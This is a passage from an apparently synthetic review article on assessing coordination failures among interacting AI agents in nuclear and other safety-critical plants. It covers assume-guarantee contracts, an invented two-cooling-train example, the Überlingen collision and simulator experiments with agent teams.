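# Safety assessment of systems of interacting AI agents in nuclear and other safety-critical plants

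## AI agents in plants and how plant safety is shown

The safety assessment of interacting AI agents is a part of safety engineering that examines whether several AI programs sharing information, procedures or equipment in a plant could together cause a hazard, even when each works as its designers specified. Such a hazard is called a coordination failure. The subject draws on nuclear safety, process safety (the equivalent discipline in chemical plants and refineries) and decades of research into how people work with automation. It focuses mainly on nuclear power plants, because nuclear law requires a plant's operating company to demonstrate safety in advance and in writing.

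An AI agent is software that reads information, decides what to do and calls tools to do it. The part that decides is now usually a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece from the text it receives. A tool is any other program that the agent can call, such as a search of the procedure library, a query to the plant's database or, in principle, a command to a valve. A chatbot that answers only from its training is not an agent, but it becomes one if it has a search tool and chooses its own queries. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another.

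### How agents affect one another

Messages are the most visible link between agents. The text one agent generates becomes part of another's input, and the designer has to choose which agents receive it. If a message goes to the whole group, every agent may answer at once. Sending it to a single agent keeps the order clear but leaves the others without the information.

Shared records link agents more slowly. One agent adds a line to a list of open questions or drafts a paragraph of a work order, and another reads it an hour or a month later. The two agents don't have to run at the same time, and the people who built them may never have met. Tools also link agents. An agent that has just queried the plant database has newer information than the rest of its group, and two agents with permission to write to the same record can overwrite each other's entries. Finally, the plant itself connects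 them. If one agent opens a valve, the flow and temperature that another agent reads will change. Agents that don't control equipment can cause the same kind of change, with a delay, when people act on their advice.

All of these links depend on timing, and a language model does not take in information continuously. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a conference paper from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, bases much of its analysis on the "context snapshot", the information an agent holds when it starts to generate an answer. The software that runs the agent gathers instructions, recent messages, summaries and tool results into one block of text and passes it to the model. While the model generates its answer, it receives nothing new unless the software interrupts it, cancels the answer or starts it again.

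Suppose an agent receives a snapshot at 10:14 that lists a cooling pump as available. A technician takes the pump out of service at 10:15, and at 10:16 the agent completes a well-reasoned answer that relies on it. The agent has not malfunctioned, and a reviewer who checked the answer against the snapshot would find no error. A tool call partway through the answer can bring in current data, but it can also update one reading while the rest stay old. Two agents in the same conversation may also hold different snapshots, because their software assembled them at different times or shortened the conversation history differently.

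### A workroom for nuclear operations

Hildebrandt develops these ideas through a design for a "workroom", a shared communication space in which several agents and the plant's staff follow daily operation together. The workroom runs alongside the control room without replacing any part of it, and licensed operators keep command of the plant. The agents maintain an overview, find and compare information, and challenge claims that lack support.

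Each agent has a narrow duty and an explicit limit on what it may claim. The paper's main example has five:

| Agent | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations coordinator | Keeps the overall picture, asks the specialists for evidence, prepares briefings | Issues no plant commands; does not present an open disagreement as agreement |
| Alarm monitor | Follows active, new and unacknowledged alarms, with times | Does not diagnose causes without explicit evidence |
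| Procedure agent | Finds the relevant procedure sections, their entry conditions and cautions | Does not assert that the plant meets a condition unless current data confirm it |
| Conversation listener | Summarises what operators discuss, commit to and leave open | Does not treat informal talk as fact until someone confirms it |
| Safety reviewer | Challenges stale readings, weak assumptions and early conclusions | Does not dominate the discussion or raise alarm without evidence |

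Other agents could join them, such as a specialist in one type of equipment or one that monitors the staff's workload. Specialists may work in separate rooms and send short updates to an integration room, so that irrelevant detail stays out of the coordinator's limited context.

The agents have read-only access to the plant. They can query signal values, alarm summaries and equipment status, and search procedures and reports of past events. Hildebrandt wants every result to include its source and time, so that "the valve is closed" always comes with how and when the agent established it. He considers read-only access for agents, with command authority reserved for humans, the most defensible starting point in many safety-critical settings. The agents may still write to shared documents such as the situation summary. For these, he wants a version history, a check for conflicting edits and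 a display that shows people each change.

Hildebrandt recommends using several agents in a plant only where the work divides naturally, as it does with parallel streams of information, long-running monitoring or adversarial review. For simple questions and answers, he prefers one agent with good tools. A single general-purpose agent is easier to supervise because it has one context and produces one stream of answers. However, it can be overloaded, since everything relevant has to fit into that context, and its blind spots stay hidden. Several agents can watch different things in parallel, each with fewer tools and its own criteria, and one of them can work solely on finding faults in the others' conclusions. Coordinating them takes extra messages, summaries and tool calls, and creates more chances for stale or inconsistent information. Hildebrandt calls this a coordination tax.

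The paper makes a plausible design argument but reports no trial of the workroom in a plant or a simulator, so it does not show how large the coordination tax is or whether the benefit of divided attention exceeds it. Hildebrandt also states that free conversation among agents would be unreliable and lists ways it could fail, including stale answers and false agreement.

### What plants use now

Operating plants have adopted AI quickly, though mostly in simpler forms than the workroom. In October 2026 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly all of the 94 US power reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. Its article, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length, describes the products of two suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, and stresses that their language models report to humans and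 are kept out of plant operations. Nuclear plants document their regulatory compliance and their response to every problem, however small, and the tools are mainly used to search these records and help staff file new ones.

The most widely available of them is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which Atomic Canyon (2026) opened to the North American fleet in August after six months of pilot use. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One of its two assistants answers questions from industry documents and cites the source records. The other searches operating experience, which is the industry's collection of reports on past events and faults. Atomic Canyon also makes Neutron, a separate product that works inside an individual plant. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual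 assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes Neutron as connected to the plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Diablo Canyon in California installed an early version in 2024.

The accuracy of these tools is harder to establish. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, writes that field work at Diablo Canyon proved the technology could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors. The article is good evidence that plants have bought the tools, but weak evidence about how often they are wrong, because it relies largely on company statements and gives no error rate.

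Some plants build their own agents. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes several that employees of Southern Nuclear, a US operating company, made with Microsoft's Copilot software. One, in use since June 2025, finds operating experience for teams that prepare maintenance or respond to equipment problems. Another retrieves safety procedures and workplace-safety guidance, and planners use it to check that a work package (the instructions for a maintenance job) contains the right safety information. Burkett, a communications manager at the company, presents each agent as an aid to staff and does not suggest that they work as a group. But both agents contribute to work packages. If another agent later read a finished package, it would take in the output of both, and the plant would have an unplanned multi-agent system.

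Some AI products for nuclear plants do more than handle documents. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with work history, operator logs and procedures to help engineers diagnose faults and respond to alarms in real time. The company says that several plants already use it. The tool has much in common with Hildebrandt's alarm monitor and procedure agent, combined in one product. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* describes a different kind of AI program, which forecasts thermal limits (caps on how hard the fuel may be run) in boiling-water reactors. According to these accounts, neither product operates equipment, but both supply information directly relevant to how people run the plant.

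### Plans for deeper use

NIVA's developers plan a modest next step, a pilot of a troubleshooting assistant in late 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assistant is expected to guide staff step by step through technical questions and suggest likely points of failure, with citations that engineers can check before acting. Nuclearn (2026) has announced a partnership with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators. The partnership's aims include decision support for operators.

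The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a more ambitious plan. In July 2026 it presented a road map for AI in its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), whose reactor core is subcritical, meaning that it cannot sustain a chain reaction unless a particle accelerator keeps feeding it neutrons. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) sets out five layers of AI: a common data infrastructure, physics-based models, control of the physical system, coordination of agents, and continuous learning. Together they cover the plant's life from design to maintenance. The road map puts agent coordination and physical control in the same architecture, whereas Hildebrandt keeps them apart. 孙 and 郑's *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (2026) reports that the accelerator, its target and the reactor are so tightly coupled that a disturbance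 in one reaches the others. This coupling makes it demanding to combine agent coordination with physical control. The article also gives the planned sequence: proof of principle, engineering verification, demonstration and only then industrial use. The facility for engineering verification is still under construction.

The United States has comparable ambitions. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, which POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes as a planned demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor. People disagree about how much work would be left to humans. The Department of Energy describes its programme as keeping humans in the loop, but 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that Rian Bahran, a senior official in the department, showed a slide in December 2025 projecting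 less than five per cent human intervention in normal operation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that this was out of line with practice in other safety-critical fields. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, feared that small AI mistakes could cascade or that staff would lose the skill to step in. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, which sells AI to the nuclear industry, expects people to stay in plant operations for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*.

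Technical evidence on AI control of plants comes from simulators. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose movements of the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power by absorbing neutrons. As they raised the number of simulated training scenarios from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of test runs that ended within one per cent of the target power rose from 6 to 92 per cent. The model also came to move a single group of rods in 95 per cent of cases, although its training data covered four kinds of movement evenly. Lee and colleagues do not present the model as a safety solution on its own. Each test covered a single manoeuvre under normal conditions, without sensor faults. The study involved only one model, so it provides no evidence about how several would behave together.

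### How a plant shows that it is safe

Nuclear engineers start from a plant's safety functions, the things it must always be able to do. International standards group these into three categories: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining radioactive material. Heat removal must continue after a reactor shuts down because radioactive decay still produces heat, around six or seven per cent of full power at first and about half a per cent a day later. In a large reactor, even half a per cent is enough to melt the fuel if cooling stops.

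An invented plant illustrates how engineers protect this function. Its fuel needs 100 litres of cooling water a second after shutdown. The plant has two duplicate sets of cooling equipment, called trains A and B, and either can cool the fuel alone. Each train has its own pump, which delivers 120 litres a second, and its own valves, heat exchanger and emergency generator.

The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to perform its function even if any one component in it fails. Designers apply it by assuming the worst single failure. If the generator for train A does not start, train B still delivers 120 litres, more than the 100 needed to keep the fuel cool, so the design passes. Two pumps of 60 litres each would together deliver enough, but losing either would leave the plant 40 litres short. The pumps must also be independent, because two large pumps that drew water through the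 same valve would both stop if that valve stuck.

It also affects daily work. When technicians take pump A apart for maintenance, the plant has only train B, and one more failure would end cooling. Operating rules allow this for a limited time, say 72 hours in the invented plant, and forbid work that would disable train B in the meantime. Staff can obey that rule only if they know which train is in service. Keeping the fuel cool therefore depends partly on the plant's records of equipment status, which are the kind of records that AI tools now search and summarise.

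The criterion does not cover common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both trains. For example, a wrong instruction for reassembling a pump can leave both pumps with the same defect if it appears in the work packages for trains A and B. Engineers guard against such failures with physical separation, different designs for equipment that does the same job, and rules such as having different teams work on the two trains.

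The cooling system is part of a broader approach called defence in depth, which uses successive independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. The usual scheme has five levels. First, sound design and maintenance keep pumps from failing. Second, alarms and control systems catch a falling flow before it leads to an accident. Third, if an accident begins anyway, safety systems such as trains A and B deal with it. Fourth, if both trains fail, portable pumps and special procedures limit the damage to the core. Fifth, off-site emergency plans protect the public if radioactive material escapes. Trains A and B belong to the same level, so a third train would strengthen that level without adding a new one. An AI assistant is hard to place in this scheme because maintenance planners, engineers who investigate alarms and emergency staff might all consult the same one, which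 would then affect several levels that are supposed to be independent.

Chemical plant engineers reason similarly but follow different rules. They speak of layers of protection and set the reliability of each automatic safety system according to the risk it has to reduce, whereas nuclear designers apply the single-failure criterion uniformly. Shutdown also differs because many chemical processes become safe once feed and heating stop, although others, such as runaway reactions, still need cooling.

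The licence holder is the organisation legally responsible for the plant's safety. British regulators call it the "dutyholder". It can buy equipment, analysis or AI software from others, but it cannot pass its responsibility on to them. If an assistant overlooks a caution and a planner leaves it out of a work package, the licence holder is responsible for the result, whatever the supplier promised.

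The licence holder presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the invented plant, one claim would be that the cooling system removes decay heat after any single failure. The supporting argument would be that either train is sufficient and that the trains share no component. The evidence would include pump tests, heat calculations, drawings that show the separation, maintenance rules, and records showing that staff follow those rules. US law does not use the term "safety case", but the safety analysis report and the other documents behind a plant's licence serve much of the same purpose.

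AI has already been used to draft such documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a test in which a US Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a task that usually takes people four to six weeks. This result concerns only speed, and experts still need to establish that each claim in the draft follows from its evidence.

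A safety case also has to change when the plant does. Suppose the invented plant used one agent to summarise equipment status and another to propose maintenance dates. The pumps and valves would be the same, and either train could still cool the fuel by itself. But the claim that technicians never disable both trains at once would now depend partly on what planners received from the two agents and on how old the agents' information was.

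## Why reviewing each agent separately misses coordination failures

A component review assesses one agent while holding the rest of the plant fixed or assuming that it works correctly. This is a reasonable place to start, because one agent is small enough to test thoroughly and its supplier can do much of the work. But the result depends on those assumptions about the rest of the plant. Suppose a reviewer shows that an agent never proposes work on train A while the equipment record lists train B as out of service. The agent is then safe if the record is right, and the record depends partly on what other agents have written in it. For the plant to be safe, something has to ensure that the record is right, and a review of one agent does not check for this.

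### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists formalize this logic as assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each component a contract that states what its surroundings must supply (the assumption) and what the component will do if they supply it (the guarantee). *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) explains that the aim is to let teams design parts separately and then use the interfaces to establish that the assembled system is correct.

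Every assumption a component makes needs support. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), that support can come from an assumption the whole system makes about its surroundings or from a sibling component's guarantee. An assumption with neither is a gap in the safety argument, even if every component has passed its own tests.

How the parts connect matters as much as their contracts. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, contains a small numerical example. A doubling component and an offset component each accept inputs below 20. The doubling component guarantees an output below twice its input, and the offset component guarantees an output below its input plus 15. A summing component adds two numbers. The whole system must keep its output below 50 for any input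 below 10.

Suppose the doubling and offset components both receive the system's input directly. Their outputs stay below 20 and 25, so the sum stays below 45 and the system meets its requirement. Now suppose the doubling component feeds the offset component, and the summing component still adds both outputs. The offset component's input stays below 20, as its contract requires. But a system input of 9.9 can now produce 19.7 from the doubling component and 34.6 from the offset component, for a total of 54.3. The system violates its requirement even though every component meets its contract. A reviewer with the three contracts but no wiring diagram could not tell the safe arrangement from the unsafe one.

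The reasoning becomes harder when two components depend on each other. John Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) examines this problem in aircraft, which regulators certify as a whole, and proposes assume-guarantee reasoning as a way to certify software components separately. Rushby's slides of the same title use the example of the software that controls an engine and the software that controls its thrust reverser, which redirects thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Each one's certificate rests on assumptions about what the other does.

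Rushby's *Compositional Certification* gives the rule for such a pair. If one program guarantees P as long as its environment ensures Q, and another guarantees Q as long as its environment ensures P, then the two together guarantee both. This reasoning is not circular if both conditions hold at the start and each program's correct behaviour at one step relies only on the other's behaviour at earlier steps, because then neither program can be the first to go wrong. Rushby adds that the programs must have no way to affect each other outside the known interfaces, even when something is faulty or malicious.

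### Two agents and two cooling trains

Two agents can pass every separate test and still disable a safety function together, as in the following example, whose details and figures are invented. A plant has two cooling trains, A and B, either of which can cool the fuel alone. A maintenance agent may release train A, or take it out of service, so that technicians can work on it. A test agent may release train B for periodic tests. Each agent first reads the shared equipment record and releases its own train only if the record lists the other as available. A release takes ten minutes to appear in the record, and a released train stays out of service for several hours.

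A tester reviews the maintenance agent by connecting it to a simulated record and running a thousand cases. In some cases train B is available, and in others it is out of service or the record does not respond. The agent passes every case because it releases train A only when the record lists train B as available. The test agent also passes every case when the same review is run with the trains reversed.

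The maintenance agent reads the record at 09:00, finds train B available and releases train A. At 09:06 the test agent reads the record, which still lists train A as available, and releases train B. The plant now has no cooling train in service, although the record lists both as available until 09:10. This is not yet an accident, but if the reactor shut down at that moment, the plant could not remove its decay heat.

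How often this happens depends on when the agents act. Suppose first that each makes 50 releases a year at random times, independently of the other. For any one release of train A, a release of train B causes an overlap if it comes less than ten minutes before or less than ten minutes after, a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a particular release of train B falls in that window with a probability of 20/525,600. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairs of releases. The expected number of overlaps is therefore

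50 × 50 × 2 × 10 / 525,600 ≈ 0.1 a year,

or roughly one in ten years.

Now suppose a planner puts both jobs on one weekly work order, which the plant issues 50 times a year. Each agent starts at a random moment within the same hour. To find the chance of an overlap, draw a square 60 minutes wide and 60 minutes high, with the maintenance agent's start time along one side and the test agent's along the other. The pairs of times at least ten minutes apart fill two triangles in opposite corners. Both triangles have two sides of 50 minutes, so together they cover 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 3,600 square minutes. That is (50/60)², or about 69 per cent. In the remaining 31 per cent of weeks the second agent reads the record too early, which gives

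50 × (1 − (50/60)²) ≈ 15 overlaps a year.

The work order has raised the rate about 160-fold without changing either agent. Each still reads the record before every release and obeys it, so the thousand test cases would give the same result under both schedules. A more careful tester could delay the simulated record by ten minutes and find that the agent acts on old information. But the tester could not say how often this would matter, because that depends on when the other agent acts, and the work order that schedules them together is in neither agent's specification.

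Ordinary operation could also falsely reassure staff. In about 35 weeks of the year, whichever agent acts later would find the other train already out of service and wait, as its designers intended, so staff who looked through the logs would see the check working most of the time. Even if the delay in the record were cut from ten minutes to one, the weekly work order would still cause 50 × (1 − (59/60)²), or about 1.7, overlaps a year. That is far more than with a ten-minute delay and agents acting at random times.

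The example leaves out the operator who would normally have to approve a release. That operator could catch the overlap by inspecting the pumps in person or reading their state from independent instruments, but would miss it by checking only the record the agents used.

Writing out the contracts reveals the fault without any calculation:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | The record shows the present state of train B | Releases train A only if the record lists train B as available |
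| Test agent | The record shows the present state of train A | Releases train B only if the record lists train A as available |
| Equipment record | Each agent reports its releases | Shows every release within ten minutes |

Both agents assume that the record shows the present state, but nothing guarantees this, because the record can be up to ten minutes out of date. Rushby's two-way rule does not cover the agents either, because each can act on what was true a moment ago while the other does the same.

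### Messages in natural language

The equipment record is an easy case because its entries have few possible values and a program can check both an entry and its age. Agents built on language models often send each other sentences instead, and these can be ambiguous. "Train B is fine for this afternoon" could mean that the train works, that it is in service now, or that someone has agreed to keep it in service until evening. An agent that wants to release train A needs that agreement, so a message saying only that train B works is not enough.

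Putting messages between agents in a form with fixed fields for status, time and source removes some ambiguity. A program can then reject a message with a missing time or an unknown status, but it cannot tell from the form alone whether the sending agent understood the plant correctly. A reviewer also cannot list every sentence an agent might receive, as they could the positions of a switch. The same sentence may produce different actions on different runs, so a test of the receiving agent covers only a sample of its behaviour.

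Designers can specify an agent's tool use more exactly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks contracts against the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A contract can also require an eventual response to a certain event, and the obligation stays open until the response arrives.

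A similar contract for the cooling trains could require each agent to query the record before it calls the release tool. This would catch an agent that skipped the query, but not the overlap at 09:06, because both agents made their calls in the right order. Checking each agent's sequence separately has the same limitation as the component review, even though it happens later and uses live data.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, connect several contracts into a chain in which each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. Each guarantee holds only with some probability. Their example is a care-home robot visiting three residents. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The second checks the plan against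 current conditions and blocks a room that is closed for a clinical procedure. The third limits the robot's force and movement as it acts.

The chain covers a single agent. Its first layer can certify that a plan follows an authorised human request, but not the content or intent of messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues leave the extension to several agents open, and give it the highest priority among structural extensions once the remaining single-agent problems are solved. They suggest a provenance layer that would trace every instruction back to a verified person. In the cooling example, this layer would establish that a planner had ordered the test of train B, but the test agent would still have no information that train A had gone out of service six minutes earlier.

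In classical assume-guarantee reasoning, any violation of an assumption voids the guarantee. This suits language poorly because messages are often nearly right. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small violation weakens the guarantee only a little. That requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another, which they acknowledge does not yet exist for the meanings that language models handle. Their position paper argues for the design but does not show how well the layers would work in practice.

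A plant that owns and configures all its agents can still have coordination failures. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider systems in which one organisation controls every agent. They describe failures such as "deficient theory of mind", where an agent works from wrong assumptions about another agent's knowledge, goals or behaviour. They conclude that analysing single agents cannot ensure the safety of the group. Their report is general guidance for organisations, not a study of plants, but the two-train example meets its conditions of common ownership, a shared purpose and no malice.

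### The Überlingen collision

In one aviation accident, two sources of control worked against each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and advises the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two devices coordinate their first advice so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

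BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, published the official account in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). At 21:34:49 UTC, the controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction at 21:35:03. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

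Either TCAS or the controller alone could have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. BFU also judged that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. In contract terms, TCAS relied on the assumption that both crews would follow its advice, which the controller's instruction broke. The controller assumed that the Boeing would stay level while the Tupolev descended, but the TCAS advice to the Boeing broke that assumption.

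Under aviation rules, once a pilot reported a TCAS advisory, the controller was to leave that aircraft's flight path alone until the conflict was over. This safeguard depended on a prompt radio report, because TCAS did not send its advice to the ground automatically. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls, and the controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. The Boeing's crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. The controller did not take it in, partly because another aircraft was calling him at the next workstation.

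At Überlingen, some parts of the system did fail individually. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. He was covering two workstations alone while technicians had taken the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines out of service. The Tupolev's crew broke their operator's rules by acting against the TCAS advice, although the operator's manual also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no evidence of a TCAS malfunction. A review of TCAS alone would have found little wrong, because the contradiction was in the rules that connected it to controllers and crews. BFU counted this poor integration among the systemic causes.

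The BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless complying was too dangerous. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS that priority in November 2003. The rule requires both crews to follow TCAS's advice, a guarantee the system had lacked.

### Safety as a property of the system

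In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2012) argues that engineers should expect such problems. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes, in a passage that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes. A valve that reliably opens on command can still cause an accident if the command comes at the wrong time. In the process-industry magazine *Control*, Leveson attributes accidents that occur "even though nothing failed" to complex interactions and increasingly tight coupling between components, which software makes worse.

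Leveson concludes that safety is a problem of control more than of failure, and that engineers should rely less on redundancy. In the invented plant, for example, more reliable pumps would leave the 15 overlaps a year unchanged. A third train would help, but only until another agent was allowed to release it on the same terms. STPA, the hazard analysis based on her approach, therefore starts from the plant's whole control structure.

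One reply to Leveson is to use strict interface contracts. If engineers can write down and enforce everything that components need from one another, they can go back to reviewing one component at a time. This is possible for the cooling trains. Suppose designers replace the agents' reading of the record with a reservation. An agent must now get permission from a small program before it releases a train. The program handles one request at a time and refuses if the other train is out or reserved. When the work order starts both agents within the same minute, one receives permission and the other waits. Overlaps fall to zero under either schedule, provided that the program works and no one releases a train without its permission. An interlock could enforce the same condition on the equipment itself.

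After this change, separate reviews are informative again. One reviewer can check the reservation program, which is short, ordinary software, and another can check that neither agent can release a train without permission. The supplier can replace the test agent's language model without revisiting the argument that both trains stay in service, because that argument no longer depends on what the model decides. Contracts on the model's own behaviour are less durable. Bensalem and colleagues note that if the model changes, the structure of the contracts stays the same, but engineers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs.

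I find the reply convincing for such a case, but Leveson is still partly right, because someone had to examine both agents, the record and the work order together to discover that the plant needed a reservation.

 

The reply holds only if Rushby's conditions are met. The properties in a contract must make sense at the interface, so that a reviewer can evaluate them locally, and they must combine into a property of the whole system. The architecture must also guarantee that components interact only through the known interfaces. He names two architectures designed to do this, one for safety and one for security. If a component is too complex to verify in advance, a monitor can check its contract during operation, provided the contract is one that a program can evaluate. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes this approach for aerospace.

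Much of Hildebrandt's workroom would not meet these conditions. A program could partly ensure that the procedure agent relies on current data by rejecting any reading older than, say, two minutes. But it takes interpretation to judge whether the coordinator's briefing presents an unresolved disagreement as agreement. Contracts can protect the workroom's data queries and edits to shared documents, but its discussions need an assessment of the agents and staff together.

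People and equipment also create connections that don't appear in any software interface. A technician might close a valve on train B after a telephone call, without going through the reservation program. In a chemical plant, two units may draw cooling water from the same pipe. An agent that opens a valve for one unit then reduces the flow to the other without sending a message. Engineers who know about the pipe can state a minimum water pressure as an assumption of each unit and make the supply system responsible for maintaining it. If they overlook the pipe, both units can pass their reviews without that assumption.

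## How groups of AI agents have failed in experiments

The two-train example is invented, but researchers have connected real groups of AI agents to reactor simulators and recorded what went wrong. Others have studied such groups in simulated markets, committees and software teams. These experiments show that some coordination failures occur, but they are a poor guide to how often those failures would occur in an operating plant, because the tasks, models and incentives are different there.

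### A simulated reactor restart

*Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). Both worked on a simulator of a small pressurised-water reactor. According to Cha's (2026) slides of the same title, the International Atomic Energy Agency distributes this simulator for education and training, and the simulated plant would generate 45 megawatts of electricity.

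The task was to trip the reactor (shut it down quickly) and then return it to full power. The procedure has 26 steps and 66 actions. After confirming the trip, the agents check pressures, steam flow and boron concentration, and withdraw the control rods in stages. They then dilute the boron in the cooling water. Boron absorbs neutrons, so dilution gradually brings the reactor to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. Finally, they raise the power and start the turbine.

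In one arrangement, a single agent did everything in one long conversation. The other used a team in which a planner looked up the procedure and proposed actions, a leader approved them or sent them back with corrections, and an executor passed approved actions to the simulator. All the agents used a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each arrangement ran 100 times. The team's completion rate was 78.46 per cent, compared with 66.12 per cent for the single agent. The team took about as long and cost 59 per cent more, though still only 33 cents a run.

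Cha and colleagues report completion rates of 66.12 per cent for the single agent and 78.46 per cent for the team. They define the rate as the percentage of runs that completed the scenario, but 100 runs can only produce whole percentages. The figures would fit a count of steps. With 26 steps in each of 100 runs, there are 2,600 steps, and the rates match 1,719 and 2,040 completed steps. If the rates do count steps, the single agent completed about 17 steps in an average run and the team about 20. The share of runs that reached full power could then be no higher than these percentages and might be much lower. Cha and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Steps in the same run also depend on one another, so 2,600 steps provide less evidence for the comparison than the same number of independent steps would.

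Errors were concentrated in steps 14 to 26, from rod withdrawal onwards, where the actions depend most on one another. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* analyses the same scenario and has the same two percentages, so it almost certainly concerns the same experiment. It distinguishes three ways in which the agents went wrong, each illustrated here with an invented instance:

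- In context overwriting, newer material in a long conversation displaces a constraint that the agent retrieved earlier. An agent might read at step 14 that dilution must stop if the neutron count rises too fast, take in dozens of readings and messages, and then dilute at step 17 without applying the limit.
- In verification omission, the agent skips a check that the procedure requires. It might command a group of rods to withdraw and move on without reading their position, so that a stuck rod goes unnoticed.
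- In rejection deadlock, the leader and planner never arrive at an approved plan. The leader might reject a dilution plan because it has no stopping point, and the planner might reword it without adding one. They repeat this until the software's limit on attempts ends the run.

Cha and colleagues attribute the single agent's failures mainly to context overwriting. In the team, the leader stopped faulty plans before they reached the simulator, but stalled rejection cycles accounted for "a substantial portion" of the remaining failures. A single agent cannot stall this way because it has no leader to reject its plans. Cha and colleagues give no rates for context overwriting, stopped plans or stalled cycles, so readers cannot compare the errors the leader prevented with the stalls it caused. *Failure Modes* concludes more broadly that each mechanism in the team reduced some failures and introduced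 others. It recommends choosing between designs based on evidence about particular failures rather than overall completion.

The completion rate counts a stall and a wrong action alike, although their effects on safety differ greatly. If the team stalls before dilution begins, the reactor stays shut down. If it stalls while pumps are still adding water without boron, the reactor keeps moving towards criticality until an operator or an automatic system stops the pumps. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what happens when the agents cannot agree on a plan. *From Detection to Action* (2026) presents a multi-agent workflow for handling faults in process plants, with a safety fallback for when no plan passes the workflow's checks.

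Sharing information among the agents may also have made retrieval errors harder to catch. The single agent searched the procedure database about 61 times a run. The team needed only 12 searches because every agent could read what the planner had found. But fewer searches leave fewer chances to replace a wrong passage. If the planner retrieves the wrong section, the leader may check the resulting plan against that same section. Cha and colleagues did not test for this. Their leader and planner also ran on the same model, so the leader's approval is weaker evidence than an independent person's signature.

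### Choosing which agent acts next

*Effect of State-Driven Rule-Based Supervisory Prompt Design on Routing Stability* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate KAERI experiment on how a supervisor agent passes control to other agents during the response to a ruptured steam-generator tube, a fault that lets reactor coolant leak into the steam circuit. The supervisor only decides whether the next turn goes to the planning agents, to a manager that handles the operator's approval, to the agents that work the simulator, or back to the operator.

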